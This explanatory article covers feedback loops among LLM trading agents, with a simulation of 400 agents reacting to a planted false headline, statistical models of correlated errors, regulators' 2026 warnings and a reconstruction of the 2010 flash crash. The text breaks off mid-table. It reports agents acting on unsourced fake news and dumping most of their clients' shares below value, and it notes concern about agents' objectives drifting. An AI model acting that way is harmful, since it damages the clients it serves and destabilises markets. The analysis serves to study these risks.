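# Feedback loops and flash crashes among agents that react to the same signal

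## How a shared signal can move many agents at once

A feedback loop among automated agents arises when many programs read the same source, act on it in the same way, and thereby change what it shows. The programs do not need to communicate with each other. In a financial market, the result can be a flash crash, a deep fall in price that happens and largely reverses within minutes. The best-known one hit US shares on 6 May 2010. Older trading programs follow fixed rules, while the newer ones are agents built on large language models, which read text and figures, reason about them, and then place an order without waiting for a person.

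A shared signal is a piece of information that many agents read at about the same time, such as a headline, a price, or a web page that shows whether an online service is working. An agent fleet is a large group of agents that use the same or similar models, prompts and data sources.

### One headline, 400 agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated 400 agents that each manage 300 shares of the same company for a small investor. The share trades at its true value of $100. All the agents poll a news feed, meaning they check it for changes at intervals. Ten minutes into the hour, the feed carries a false, unsourced report that US regulators are investigating the company's accounts. Before running the simulation, Wang and Saxena showed the headline and a 300-share position to three commercial language models, then built the agents to trade as the models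 had.

An agent of this kind has a decision cycle of about 240 seconds, in which it reads its inputs, decides and acts before reading them again. (Wang and Saxena timed this on TradingAgents, an open-source design in which several model-driven analysts and a risk manager confer before a trader decides. They used its fastest configuration, so 240 seconds is a lower bound.) Because the agents' cycles are staggered, some read the headline seconds after it appears and others almost four minutes later. The first orders therefore arrive about four minutes after the headline, and the last about eight minutes after it.

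Nearly all of those orders are sales. When shown the headline, the models from DeepSeek and Google sold every time, and OpenAI's sold 77% of the time. A model that sold got rid of all or nearly all of its shares. The headline reaches 14 of every 15 agents, so a fleet that runs on DeepSeek's model places orders to sell about 112,000 shares within four minutes.

On a real exchange, the orders would arrive at an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell a stock. These offers are limit orders, which execute only at a set price or better. Many come from market makers, firms that continuously quote a buying and a selling price and earn the difference. A market maker that buys 300 shares from one agent can usually resell them soon afterwards. When several hundred agents all sell, there are few buyers, and the market maker is left holding stock that is losing value. *Fake News, Real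 Crashes* (2026), a study of planted news and trading agents, describes such orders as a single correlated flow that a market maker cannot offset. The firm can protect itself by quoting a lower price, quoting for fewer shares, or not quoting at all.

A market is liquid when others are willing to trade near the current price. Price impact is how far the price moves for each unit bought or sold, and it grows as liquidity shrinks. Wang and Saxena's simulation has no order book, only price impact. In their calm market, each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, so an agent that sells its 300 shares lowers it by 12 cents. If the whole fleet sold and nobody bought, a $100 share would fall by about $45.

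Value traders buy when the price is below what the asset is worth and sell when it is above. In this market they buy 80 shares a second for every dollar of discount, while the agents sell about 470 shares a second, so purchases match sales only when the price is nearly $6 below the asset's value. In the run that Wang and Saxena plotted, the price fell further, to about $91. Two features of the simulation probably explain the extra drop. Price impact rises up to fivefold as the price becomes more volatile, to reflect how liquidity thinned in 2010. Orders also arrive in lumps, and at the fivefold level a single agent's sale moves the price by 60 cents. Once the agents run out of shares, the value traders keep buying and the price recovers within minutes. By then the agents have sold 63% of their clients' shares at least 5% below what they were worth.

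Speed did much of the damage. When a single sell program puts 120,000 shares, slightly more than the fleet sold, into the same market over ten minutes, the price falls by only 2.6%. (That is still a thin market, roughly that of a little-traded stock. A heavily traded share would take more agents to crash.)

Meanwhile the agents have started another cycle, and their inputs now include a price well below that of five minutes earlier. The one agent in 15 that never received the headline still holds its shares. What it does next depends on which model it runs on. Wang and Saxena also tested the models on price falls without any news. After a 6% fall in five minutes, with the position already at a 3% loss, DeepSeek's model sold in 89% of cases. OpenAI's never traded without a headline. Google's bought more shares in up to 67% of cases when it had only just acquired its position, but sold in up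 to a third of cases when it was already losing money.

### Two distinctions

An outside signal, such as a headline, can start a fall in price. Selling does not change the headline, so the number of agents that will sell on it does not depend on how many already have. A feedback loop requires a signal that the agents themselves move, such as the price. A sale lowers the price, which prompts another sale, which lowers it further. The loop dies out if the feedback gain, the size of the further price move that agents cause in response to a move of one unit, is below one. At one or above, the total price move keeps growing.

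Agents' trades can change measured volatility, just as they change the price. If traders pull back when volatility rises, each remaining order moves the price further, and measured volatility rises again. Even a news report that looks like an outside signal may describe a plunge in a share price that the agents' own sales caused.

The models' answers show that a model can react to a headline but not to price moves, so it helps to consider the two signals separately. Agents running on OpenAI's model can start a crash because the model sells on the headline, but they cannot deepen a fall that began elsewhere because it ignores price moves. Agents running on DeepSeek's model can do both. With no headline, the sell program lowered the price by 2.6% on its own, and by 6.7% on average when 400 agents traded as DeepSeek's model did. The feedback loop caused the extra fall.

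Most of these runs used a table of the models' earlier answers instead of querying the models. To check this shortcut, Wang and Saxena had OpenAI's model make a new decision for every agent after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the table. This is good evidence that the shortcut does not cause the crash after the headline, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because OpenAI's model is the one that does not trade on price alone.

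The other distinction is between common response, in which agents act alike because they read the same signal in the same way, and herding, in which they copy others against or without their own information. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001), a review of research on investors, calls common response "spurious" herding and copying "intentional" herding. The headline sales were purely common response, because Wang and Saxena put their question to each model in separate calls, and no call included another agent's answer.

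Trading records seldom show whether agents reacted independently to the same signal or copied one another, because a burst of sales at 10:14 looks the same either way. Redemptions from investment funds are similarly ambiguous. Investors may pull their money out because they doubt the economy, because other investors are leaving, or for both reasons, as the European Central Bank noted in a May 2026 research bulletin on AI agents that play a simplified redemption game. Prices make the two harder to distinguish because they reflect what everybody else has been doing. An agent may sell at a given price because its loss has reached a fixed limit, or it may be herding, selling because it infers from the fall that others know something.

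The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding other agents' trades would stop copying, but it would not have prevented the sales triggered by the false headline, because each agent read the headline for itself. Requiring a second source before an agent may act would have prevented those sales, but it would not stop agents from selling because the price is falling.

If bad news is true, each agent that reacts to it is right to sell promptly, but their combined selling can push the price too low. When Wang and Saxena made the share's true value fall by 8%, their 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value.

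### Sources without a price

When a price falls too far, anyone willing to buy can profit, and their buying helps correct it. In the simulation, the size of a fall depends heavily on these buyers, called value traders. A large burst of outside selling, sized to resemble the 2010 crash, lowers the price by 9.2% with no agents present. The same selling lowers it by 18.4% when demand from value traders is halved.

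A flash crash tends to reverse by itself because low prices attract buyers, but many shared signals have no such buyers behind them. Suppose an online service fails and thousands of agents poll its status page. When the page turns green, they all reconnect within seconds, and the load takes the service down again. The agents' reaction changes the signal they are reacting to, which creates a feedback loop, but nobody can earn a quick profit by stepping in. The operator can add capacity or turn requests away, but both take planning, and the service may stay down for as long as the agents keep retrying.

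Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that agents might detect signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Each withdrawal adds to the strain that the remaining agents detect. Deposits do not get cheaper as others leave, so no bargain hunters come in, and the bank must cover the withdrawals from its own reserves or borrow the cash.

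Three measures could damp such feedback loops, in markets and elsewhere. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits activity once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay on orders or messages. Jitter is a random delay added to each agent's schedule so that the agents do not all act at the same moment.

### Why central banks raised the question in 2026

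On 30 June 2026, Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in Sintra that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could "amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drift from the ones they started with (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). In the terms used above, this is common response feeding a loop. On this view, somebody has to be able to observe and contain what the models do together, even if each firm uses its own models well. Breeden asked whether markets need a kill switch to stop trading market-wide. The Bank is also running simulations with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, a body that serves central banks, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

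Breeden was describing a possibility, and said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though that could change quickly. Barr made a similar point in November, saying that traders who rely on a few models with overlapping training data may respond alike to new information, but that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, went a little further than the June speech. It cited recent incidents as evidence that individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics" are hard to control, and it pointed to deepening links across the financial system through common technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically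 important functions to be limited. The same article reports results from an October survey of financial firms by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms that answered in full, about 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial work of all kinds, so these figures are at best a loose guide to trading.

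Small investors may be adopting trading agents faster than the firms. The American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The risk of a crash like the one they simulated depends less on that total than on how many of the accounts hold the same stock and run on models that read a headline the same way.

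## What theory predicts about correlated agents and feedback

Adding agents steadies a market when their mistakes are unrelated, because one agent's mistaken sale usually offsets another's mistaken purchase. It helps much less when the agents share a model or a news feed, because they tend to make the same mistake at the same time. One short calculation gives the size of this effect, and another gives the conditions under which a price move caused by the agents' trades leads them to keep pushing the price in the same direction.

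### Why shared errors do not average out

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's trade into two parts. One part responds to the gap between price and value. If an agent's information puts a share's value at $120 and the share trades at $100, the $20 gap leads it to buy. The other part reflects everything else that shaped the order, such as a recent price trend, the agent's cash limits or the tone of the news. This second part averages zero over time, but at any given moment it pushes the price up or down.

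Let σ² be the variance of that remainder for a single agent, and let ρ be the average correlation between the remainders of two agents (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The sum over N agents has N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the fleet grows. The second does not contain N, so it is a floor that adding agents cannot lower. In a panel of seven language models, Ross and colleagues put this floor at 0.010, about half the variance of 0.021 for one model alone.

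The effective number of independent agents expresses the same result as a headcount. A group of n unrelated agents has an average with variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the formula to teams of language-model agents and traces it to work that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so the limit is 25 agents at a weak correlation of 0.04 and about 2.4 at a moderate correlation of 0.41.

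| Agents in the fleet | Effective number at ρ = 0.04 | Effective number at ρ = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 20.2 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 23.6 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 24.9 | 2.4 |

Suppose a market maker faces 400 agents, each as likely to sell as to buy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives σ² as p(1 − p) for agents that vote on an answer, and the same formula applies here if p is the chance of selling. If the agents are unrelated, the share that sells has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a move of one standard deviation toward selling brings 210 sellers and 190 buyers. With ρ at 0.04, the standard deviation is 10 points. With ρ at 0.41, it is 32 points, and the same one-standard-deviation move brings about 330 sellers and 70 buyers.

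Language models reach such limits in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine of them judge how one sentence relates to another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and the first five supplied 90% of that. Agents that share both a model and a prompt can be even more correlated. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 among agents running Claude Opus 5.5.

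### What mixing models can and cannot do

An obvious remedy is to run the fleet on several models. Ross and colleagues show how much this can help by dividing the remainder further into a part shared by agents of the same model family, a part shared by all agents because they face the same surroundings, and a part unique to each agent. Suppose these account for 30%, 10% and 60% of the variance. A fleet from one family then has a correlation of 0.4 and can never be worth more than 2.5 independent agents. Splitting the fleet equally among five families lowers the average correlation to 0.16 and raises the limit to about six. Even if every agent came from a different family, the limit would be ten, because all agents would still share the 10% component.

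A false headline that reaches every agent enlarges that remaining part. Mixing models still helps if some of them don't react to the headline, but it doesn't reduce an error they all take from the same text.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that manage savings for millions of clients. Kohli measures the concentration of model providers by the chance that two clients picked at random use the same one. That chance is 0.66 among users of consumer chatbots, where one provider had 80.5% of usage in September 2026, and about 0.28 among businesses that buy access to models. The effective number of independent decision-makers is at most 2.0 at consumer concentration and 2.7 at business concentration. It rises only to 3.5 with perfectly dispersed providers, because the outputs of models from different companies are also correlated.

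These figures depend heavily on how much an agent's view reflects its own client. Kohli assumes that client-specific factors account for 40% of the variance in views. If they accounted for 80%, the figure of 2.0 would rise to about 6.

A low effective number is not harmful in itself. Agents that all correctly judge a share to be underpriced will move its price towards its value faster than agents that disagree. The number is also an average over the conditions the researcher sampled. In Wang and Saxena's tests, OpenAI's model traded only on the headline, so a correlation measured in a quiet hour would not have predicted its sales.

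### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose something lowers the price by an amount x. Agents that react to the fall sell, and their sales lower the price by a further gx, where g is the feedback gain. That second fall causes a third, of g²x, and so on. The total fall T is therefore the first fall plus g times the whole, or T = x + gT, which gives:

total fall = x / (1 − g)

With a gain of 0.6, each fall in price causes another that is 0.6 times as large, so a first fall of $1 leads to further falls of 60 cents, 36 cents, 22 cents and so on, for a total of $2.50. A gain of 0.8 makes the total $5, and 0.9 makes it $10, so a small increase in gain adds far more to the total when the gain is already high. At a gain of one, every fall is as large as the last and the total has no limit, while above one the falls keep getting larger. Real agents would eventually run out of shares to sell, but the price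 could fall a long way first.

Wang and Saxena's simulation gives a sense of scale. The reactions of agents running on DeepSeek's model deepened a 2.6% fall to an average of 6.7%, which in a loop with a constant gain would imply a gain of about 0.6. (The comparison is rough, because price impact in their market rises with volatility, so the gain is not constant.)

Kohli breaks the gain down into its causes. Suppose an agent must protect $80 of a client's $100, and its rule is to hold three times the remaining $20, the cushion, in shares. It therefore holds $60 in shares. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 and the cushion shrinks to $14. The rule now allows only $42 in shares, so the agent sells $12 worth. For every 1% fall in price, it sells shares worth 1.2% of the client's wealth.

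The gain for the whole market is the product of four quantities: the agents' share of the market, the fraction of their money that follows such a rule, the amount the rule sells per unit of price fall, and the amount prices fall per unit sold. Suppose agents hold a fifth of the market, half their money follows the rule above, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%. A 1% fall then makes the agents sell 0.12% of the market, which lowers prices by another 0.6%, so the gain is 0.6.

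Kohli's critical share, the share of the market at which the gain reaches one, is a third here. It falls if more clients adopt the rule, if the rule cuts holdings more sharply, or if liquidity thins. When price impact doubles, as it may on a volatile day, the critical share halves to a sixth, so agents that hold a fifth of the market exceed it. A stable fleet can therefore become unstable within a day, even if its size and instructions stay the same.

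The critical share assumes linear impact, meaning that twice the selling moves the price twice as far. In real markets, large orders usually move the price less than proportionally. Under the commonly used square-root rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. The gain then falls as selling grows, so a cascade tends to limit itself. Kohli's own simulations use this rule, and they produced no runaway cascade at any agent share from 1% to 15%. The critical share is therefore more useful as a guide to what makes a market fragile than as a threshold for regulators to monitor.

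Correlated errors make the initial price drop larger because the agents' mistaken orders do not cancel out. The feedback gain determines how much the market amplifies that drop. Agents with different views of the news can therefore still cause a downward spiral if they all sell when prices fall.

### Why delay matters

How far value traders can hold back the loop depends on how soon the agents look at the price again.

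Suppose agents have a gain of 1.2, enough for a runaway fall, and value traders remove 10% of any remaining discount each minute. If the agents check the price one minute after a fall, they see 90% of the fall, so the next one is 1.08 times as large and the spiral continues. If they check after four minutes, they see only 66% of the fall, so the next one is 0.79 times as large and the spiral dies out.

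In this example the delay has to come before the agents read the price. If an agent reads the price at once, deliberates for four minutes and then sells, it is responding to a fall that value traders may already have partly reversed. It sells as much as it would have sold immediately, and the sale does less damage only because the market has had time to recover.

Delaying sales also achieves little if nobody is buying. Kohli shows that if every sale lowers the price permanently, spreading a large sale over several days does not change the total loss, so agents that sell after a set loss will still sell. Spreading the sale out does help if the market gradually absorbs it. If price impact is linear and the market absorbs 5% of the imbalance each day, a sale spread evenly over ten days leaves the price down about 20% less at its lowest point than an immediate sale would.

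Past crashes offer some support for the theory. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) compares actual price falls with those that a general model of price impact predicts from the quantities sold. Prices fell further than predicted in two flash crashes, and less far in the crash of 1929. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that rapid selling made the flash crashes worse and that slower selling steadied prices in 1929. They also think that less integrated markets helped in 1929, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

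### Portfolio insurance and the buyers who stayed away

The value traders in these examples know what the asset is worth, but in October 1987 many investors did not know whether a falling price meant a bargain or signaled further trouble.

Portfolio insurance was a formula that large investors used to limit losses. They sold shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as the market fell and bought them back as it rose. Such formulas covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to figures Kohli cites. On 19 October 1987, US share prices had by far their largest one-day fall up to then, as Shiller (1988) recounts in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*. No significant news explained the fall, and many people blamed the formulas, but traditional models could not explain how a relatively small amount of selling had moved prices so far.

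*Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) offers an explanation based on what investors learn from prices. An investor who sees a price fall may reasonably suspect that the sellers know something about the shares. If the sellers are following a formula, their sales reflect no such knowledge, but the investor cannot tell. The investor therefore lowers the estimate of what the shares are worth and buys less, or sells. Demand that should have absorbed the sales disappears, and the price can drop suddenly to a much lower level. According to the article *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, Gennotte and Leland showed that insured holdings equal to 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if other investors were completely unaware of the insurers' plans.

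The instability arises because investors don't know that a formula is behind the selling, so disclosure is the natural remedy. The economist Merton Miller suggested that announcing the portfolio insurers' sales in advance might have brought buyers in sooner. An investor who knows why the insurers are selling has no reason to think worse of the shares and can treat the lower price as a bargain.

In *Market opacity and fragility*, Cespa and Vives (2026) ask why liquidity disappears when markets most need it. In an earlier version of the model (Cespa and Vives, 2023), traders can supply liquidity by trading against the crowd if they can see the order flow. If they can't, they may demand more liquidity as it becomes more expensive, and a small shortage can turn into a rout. Making order flow more visible reduces this danger, and so does having more dealers who are always present.

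Agent fleets could be more dangerous than Wang and Saxena's simulation suggests, because the simulation's value traders always know what the share is worth. On a real exchange, a buyer who saw several hundred sell orders arrive within four minutes would have to guess whether they came from informed investors or from agents that share one model and reacted to a false headline.

Shiller gave the formulas a less central role, treating portfolio insurance as one investor fashion among others. If he was right, people would still have tended to sell together without the formulas.

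### Information cascades

Investors in Gennotte and Leland's model learn from the price, whereas people in an information cascade learn from each other's decisions and end up ignoring their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can be rational.

In their simplest example, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right with probability p, and each can see what earlier people did but not their clues. The first person follows their clue, so the second can infer what it was. If the second person's clue agrees, they make the same choice. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and they toss a coin. If the first two both adopt, the third will adopt even with an unfavorable clue, because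 the first two choices together are stronger evidence than one clue. The third person's choice therefore reveals nothing about their clue, so the fourth is in the same position and also adopts, as does everyone after them.

Cascades start quickly. Even when clues are barely better than chance, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. Cascades are also often wrong. When clues are right 75% of the time, the crowd settles on the right choice 81% of the time, only slightly more often than one person acting alone would. If the later people could pool their clues, they would almost certainly choose correctly.

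Cascades can go wrong because people see others' actions without the reasons for them. If people could also see the clues behind earlier choices, enough contrary evidence would eventually change what the crowd does. A better-informed person who arrives late can also break a cascade, as can a public announcement. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that an average of one public clue per 1,000 people raises the chance of being in the right cascade after 1,000 decisions from 81% to 86%, and ten clues per 1,000 people raise it to 98%. Small announcements have large effects because a cascade depends on its first few decisions. Finer-grained choices help too, since deciding how much to buy reveals more than deciding only whether to buy.

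In markets, price changes also discourage herding. As more people buy, the price rises, which gives someone with an unfavorable clue more reason to sell. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews theoretical work in which cascades can still occur in financial markets, though it notes that one might expect these price changes to prevent herding altogether.

The cascade model applies to agent fleets only where agents have different information and can observe each other. In a cascade, people copy others and much of their separate knowledge goes unused. Agents that run on the same language model and read the same headline have little separate knowledge to begin with. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether language-model traders also copy others.

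### Overreaction to public signals

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models people who have private information and do not copy anyone, yet still rely too heavily on a shared signal. Each person wants to choose an action close to both the truth and what others choose. The model works like the newspaper beauty contest to which John Maynard Keynes compared investing, where readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

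Everyone sees one public signal, and each person also sees a private one. The public signal is useful twice over, because it says something about the truth and it is also the best available guide to what others will do. In equilibrium, the weight on the public signal is:

weight = a / (a + b(1 − r))

Here a is the precision of the public signal, b is the precision of the private one, and r is the importance of matching others, between zero and one. If the signals are equally precise, the public signal gets a weight of one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and five sixths when r is 0.8.

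In a large population, errors in private signals cancel, but the error in the public signal remains and sets a floor on the variance. Raising the weight on the public signal from one half to five sixths makes that remaining variance almost three times as large. Morris and Shin also point out that private signals may share an error, for example because they draw on the same raw material, with similar effects. Agents that run on the same model could share errors in this way even if they do their research separately.

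In the model, more precise public information does harm only when r is above 0.5 and the precision of private information, b, exceeds a / ((2r − 1)(1 − r)), where a is the precision of public information. The product in the denominator is never more than one eighth, so private signals must be at least eight times as precise as the public one. The model is therefore a weaker argument for withholding public information than many readers took it to be. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that more public information is good except in very special circumstances, and that when the two signals are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it.

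The overreaction comes from the reward for matching others. Without that reward, people weight both signals correctly. If people gain by differing from the crowd, as value traders do when they buy what others are selling, they put too much weight on their private information. Investors who must sell before the price drops have a reason to match others, but Wang and Saxena's agents had no such reward, so this model does not explain why they sold in response to the headline.

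### Models of AI and financial crises

Bank runs reward acting with the crowd much more strongly. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model investors who each decide whether to run or stay, where staying becomes less attractive as more of the others run. Suppose an investor who stays earns $4 if the bank survives and loses $20 if it fails, while one who runs earns nothing. Staying makes sense only if the bank's chance of survival is above 83%. Modest doubt about whether the others will stay is therefore enough to justify running, even if the bank would survive if everyone stayed.

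Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes such crises faster and more severe by processing information better, drawing on common data and acting quickly. Precise, shared information makes it easier for each investor to predict that others will run. Speed matters because those who leave first have the best chance of recovering their money, and in this model fast AI agents raise the risk of a crisis. AI amplifies existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing and cash shortages, so it would do less harm in a system without them. A guarantee for those who stay would weaken the motive to run. In the example above, reducing the possible loss from $20 to $1 would make staying worthwhile at any chance of survival above 20%. Danielsson and Uthemann also find that the likelihood of a crisis depends directly on how effective the authorities are.

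In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) model feedback from an asset's price to its value. A low share price can raise a company's borrowing costs, reduce the value of its collateral and damage confidence, so a fall that began as a mistake becomes partly justified. AI systems then retrain on data that include the results of their own earlier predictions. The model's multiplier is 1/(1 − r). This r, which is unrelated to Morris and Shin's, is the share of investors that use AI, multiplied by the correlation of their signals and the strength of the feedback from price to value, then divided by price impact. Meng and Chen estimate from US investment managers' quarterly holdings reports that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

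The essential assumption is that prices affect underlying values. Without it, the multiplier is exactly one, so nothing amplifies price movements, although correlated signals still make prices more volatile. Kohli's loop does not need this assumption because its agents respond to the price itself. Meng and Chen accept that borrowing and forced sales can also produce amplification.

Meng and Chen's estimate of the feedback's strength, about 0.28, deserves some caution. Their formula divides by price impact, so the loop grows stronger as each trade moves the price less. In Kohli's model the loop grows stronger as each trade moves the price more, as one would expect when sales lower the price and the lower price prompts more sales. Meng and Chen define the quantity in their formula as price impact but elsewhere treat a decline in it as a loss of market depth, although lower price impact normally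 means a deeper market. They also infer the feedback's strength from how long gaps between price and value persist, and gaps can persist for other reasons.

Even taken at face value, the estimates put the market well inside the stable region. The model is stable if the feedback strength, multiplied by a factor that depends on AI trading, is below one. With the estimated correlation of 0.60, that factor is at most 1.36, so the product is at most 0.38. The feedback works through company finances and the retraining of models, both of which take far longer than the few minutes of a flash crash.

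## Reconstructions of flash crashes

The feedback loops that can empty a market of orders within minutes run through prices, trading volume and the order book, and exchanges record all three to a fraction of a second. After a crash, investigators with access to those records can put the trades in sequence, try to identify the signal traders were reacting to, and check whether the trades themselves had changed it. The crash of 6 May 2010 has been studied far more closely than any other.

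### 6 May 2010: a seller that followed volume

US shares had been falling all day amid worries about Greece's finances. By 2:42 p.m. New York time the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 3.9%, and in the next five minutes it dropped another 573 points, or 5.5%, as Schapiro (2010), then head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told a Senate committee. No news explained the plunge, and most shares had largely recovered by 3:00.

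The fall began in Chicago, in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Traders treat it as the quickest way to bet on the whole US market, so its price usually moves first and share prices follow. Arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell in another when prices differ, keep it in line with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share.

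The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September. It begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. That was only about 3% of an average day's trading earlier in the week. But the company used a program that aimed to sell, each minute, 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

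The program's shared signal was therefore trading volume, which the other traders' activity affected. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes how each resale added to volume and so made the program sell faster.

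If each contract that the program sells changes hands five times within a minute, 100 sales add 500 contracts to volume. The program responds by selling 9% of that, or 45 more contracts, in addition to 9% of everyone else's trading volume. The gain of this loop, measured here in contracts instead of price, is therefore 0.45. It would reach one if each contract changed hands about 11 times, and from there the program would keep selling faster until it ran out of contracts.

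The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. If that was 9% of volume, the whole market traded nearly 500 contracts a second, roughly five times the pace of the previous three days. The staffs found that in one 14-second stretch just before the low, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

The program's measure, trading volume, suggested that the market could absorb more sales, but buyers who would hold their contracts were leaving. By 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level and about two seconds' trading at the pace of the crash. Volume was a poor guide to liquidity because it counts trades that have already happened, including repeated trades of the same contract.

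At that moment an automatic rule at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and soon afterwards the price began to rise. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell. It sold them during the recovery, once buyers had come back, and did much less harm. Its selling alone therefore cannot account for the depth of the fall.

### Fast traders that did not change their behavior

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, looked more closely at who was on the other side, using a record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May with codes for the buying and selling accounts. They picked out the accounts, from more than 15,000, that traded all day on the first three days without building up a position. They called the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the rest, nearly 200, Market Makers. The 16 High Frequency Traders did 34% of all trading on the days before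 the crash.

The 16 fast accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could take on many of a large seller's contracts. While prices were falling on 6 May, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. Other traders bought most of the difference. Many of them were probably selling shares or SPY at the same time, which would have passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

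The fast traders bought during the early part of the fall, then sold about 2,000 contracts in a hurry shortly before the pause, as prices dropped further. Market makers kept what they had bought until trading resumed. Kirilenko and colleagues then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. For market makers the relationship changed significantly during the crash. For the fast traders they could detect no significant change while prices were falling. (Prices fell for less than 14 minutes, so a modest change could have escaped the test.)

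This finding is relevant to agent fleets because nothing in the data suggests that the fast programs malfunctioned. They seem to have kept applying their usual rules, including a tight limit on their holdings, in a market where those rules had become harmful. An operator who checked each program against its normal behavior would have seen little wrong.

The trades also give some indication of how closely the fast accounts followed the same cues. On normal days they made about 34% of the purchases that took up somebody else's standing offer. Their share was 58% just before the lowest selling price rose and 15% just after. Their share of the corresponding sales followed nearly the same pattern around price falls. Traders that all react to the order book within milliseconds would produce figures like these. But the CFTC's confidentiality rules led Kirilenko and colleagues to report the accounts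 as a group, so the figures don't show how alike any two accounts were, or whether a few of them made most of these trades.

Their data also contain only completed trades, so they don't record when market makers cancel their offers. Those cancellations are a major part of how a flash crash happens.

The research team became more careful about causes over time. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, and described the rapid passing of contracts as "hot potato" trading. In 2017 they drew no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, because each affects the other. The regulators had based part of their account on an early draft of this research, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other.

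### The second crash, in individual shares

The E-mini was already recovering when some individual shares collapsed. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Here the signals were falling prices and doubtful data. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply or the data looked wrong, and firms told the regulators' staffs that data integrity was their first concern. Stopping is sensible for a single firm that may be trading on bad figures. But when many firms with similar rules receive similar data, they stop together and the shares lose their buyers, which can do damage even if none of the firms sells.

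Meanwhile, small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once its price falls to a set level, kept adding sales as prices dropped. The ordinary offers to buy were gone, so some of those sales went through at about a cent, matched with placeholder offers that market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price.

The two halves of the crash therefore involved different feedback loops. In Chicago, trading volume sped up a program that did not take price into account, while in the stock market, prices triggered stop-loss orders and caused other programs to withdraw.

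### Rival accounts of 2010

Other investigators have emphasized the links between exchanges, a London trader who was placing fake orders, or faulty data. The order of events helps in judging their explanations.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The large sell program starts |
| 2:40 | The London trader cancels the fake orders |
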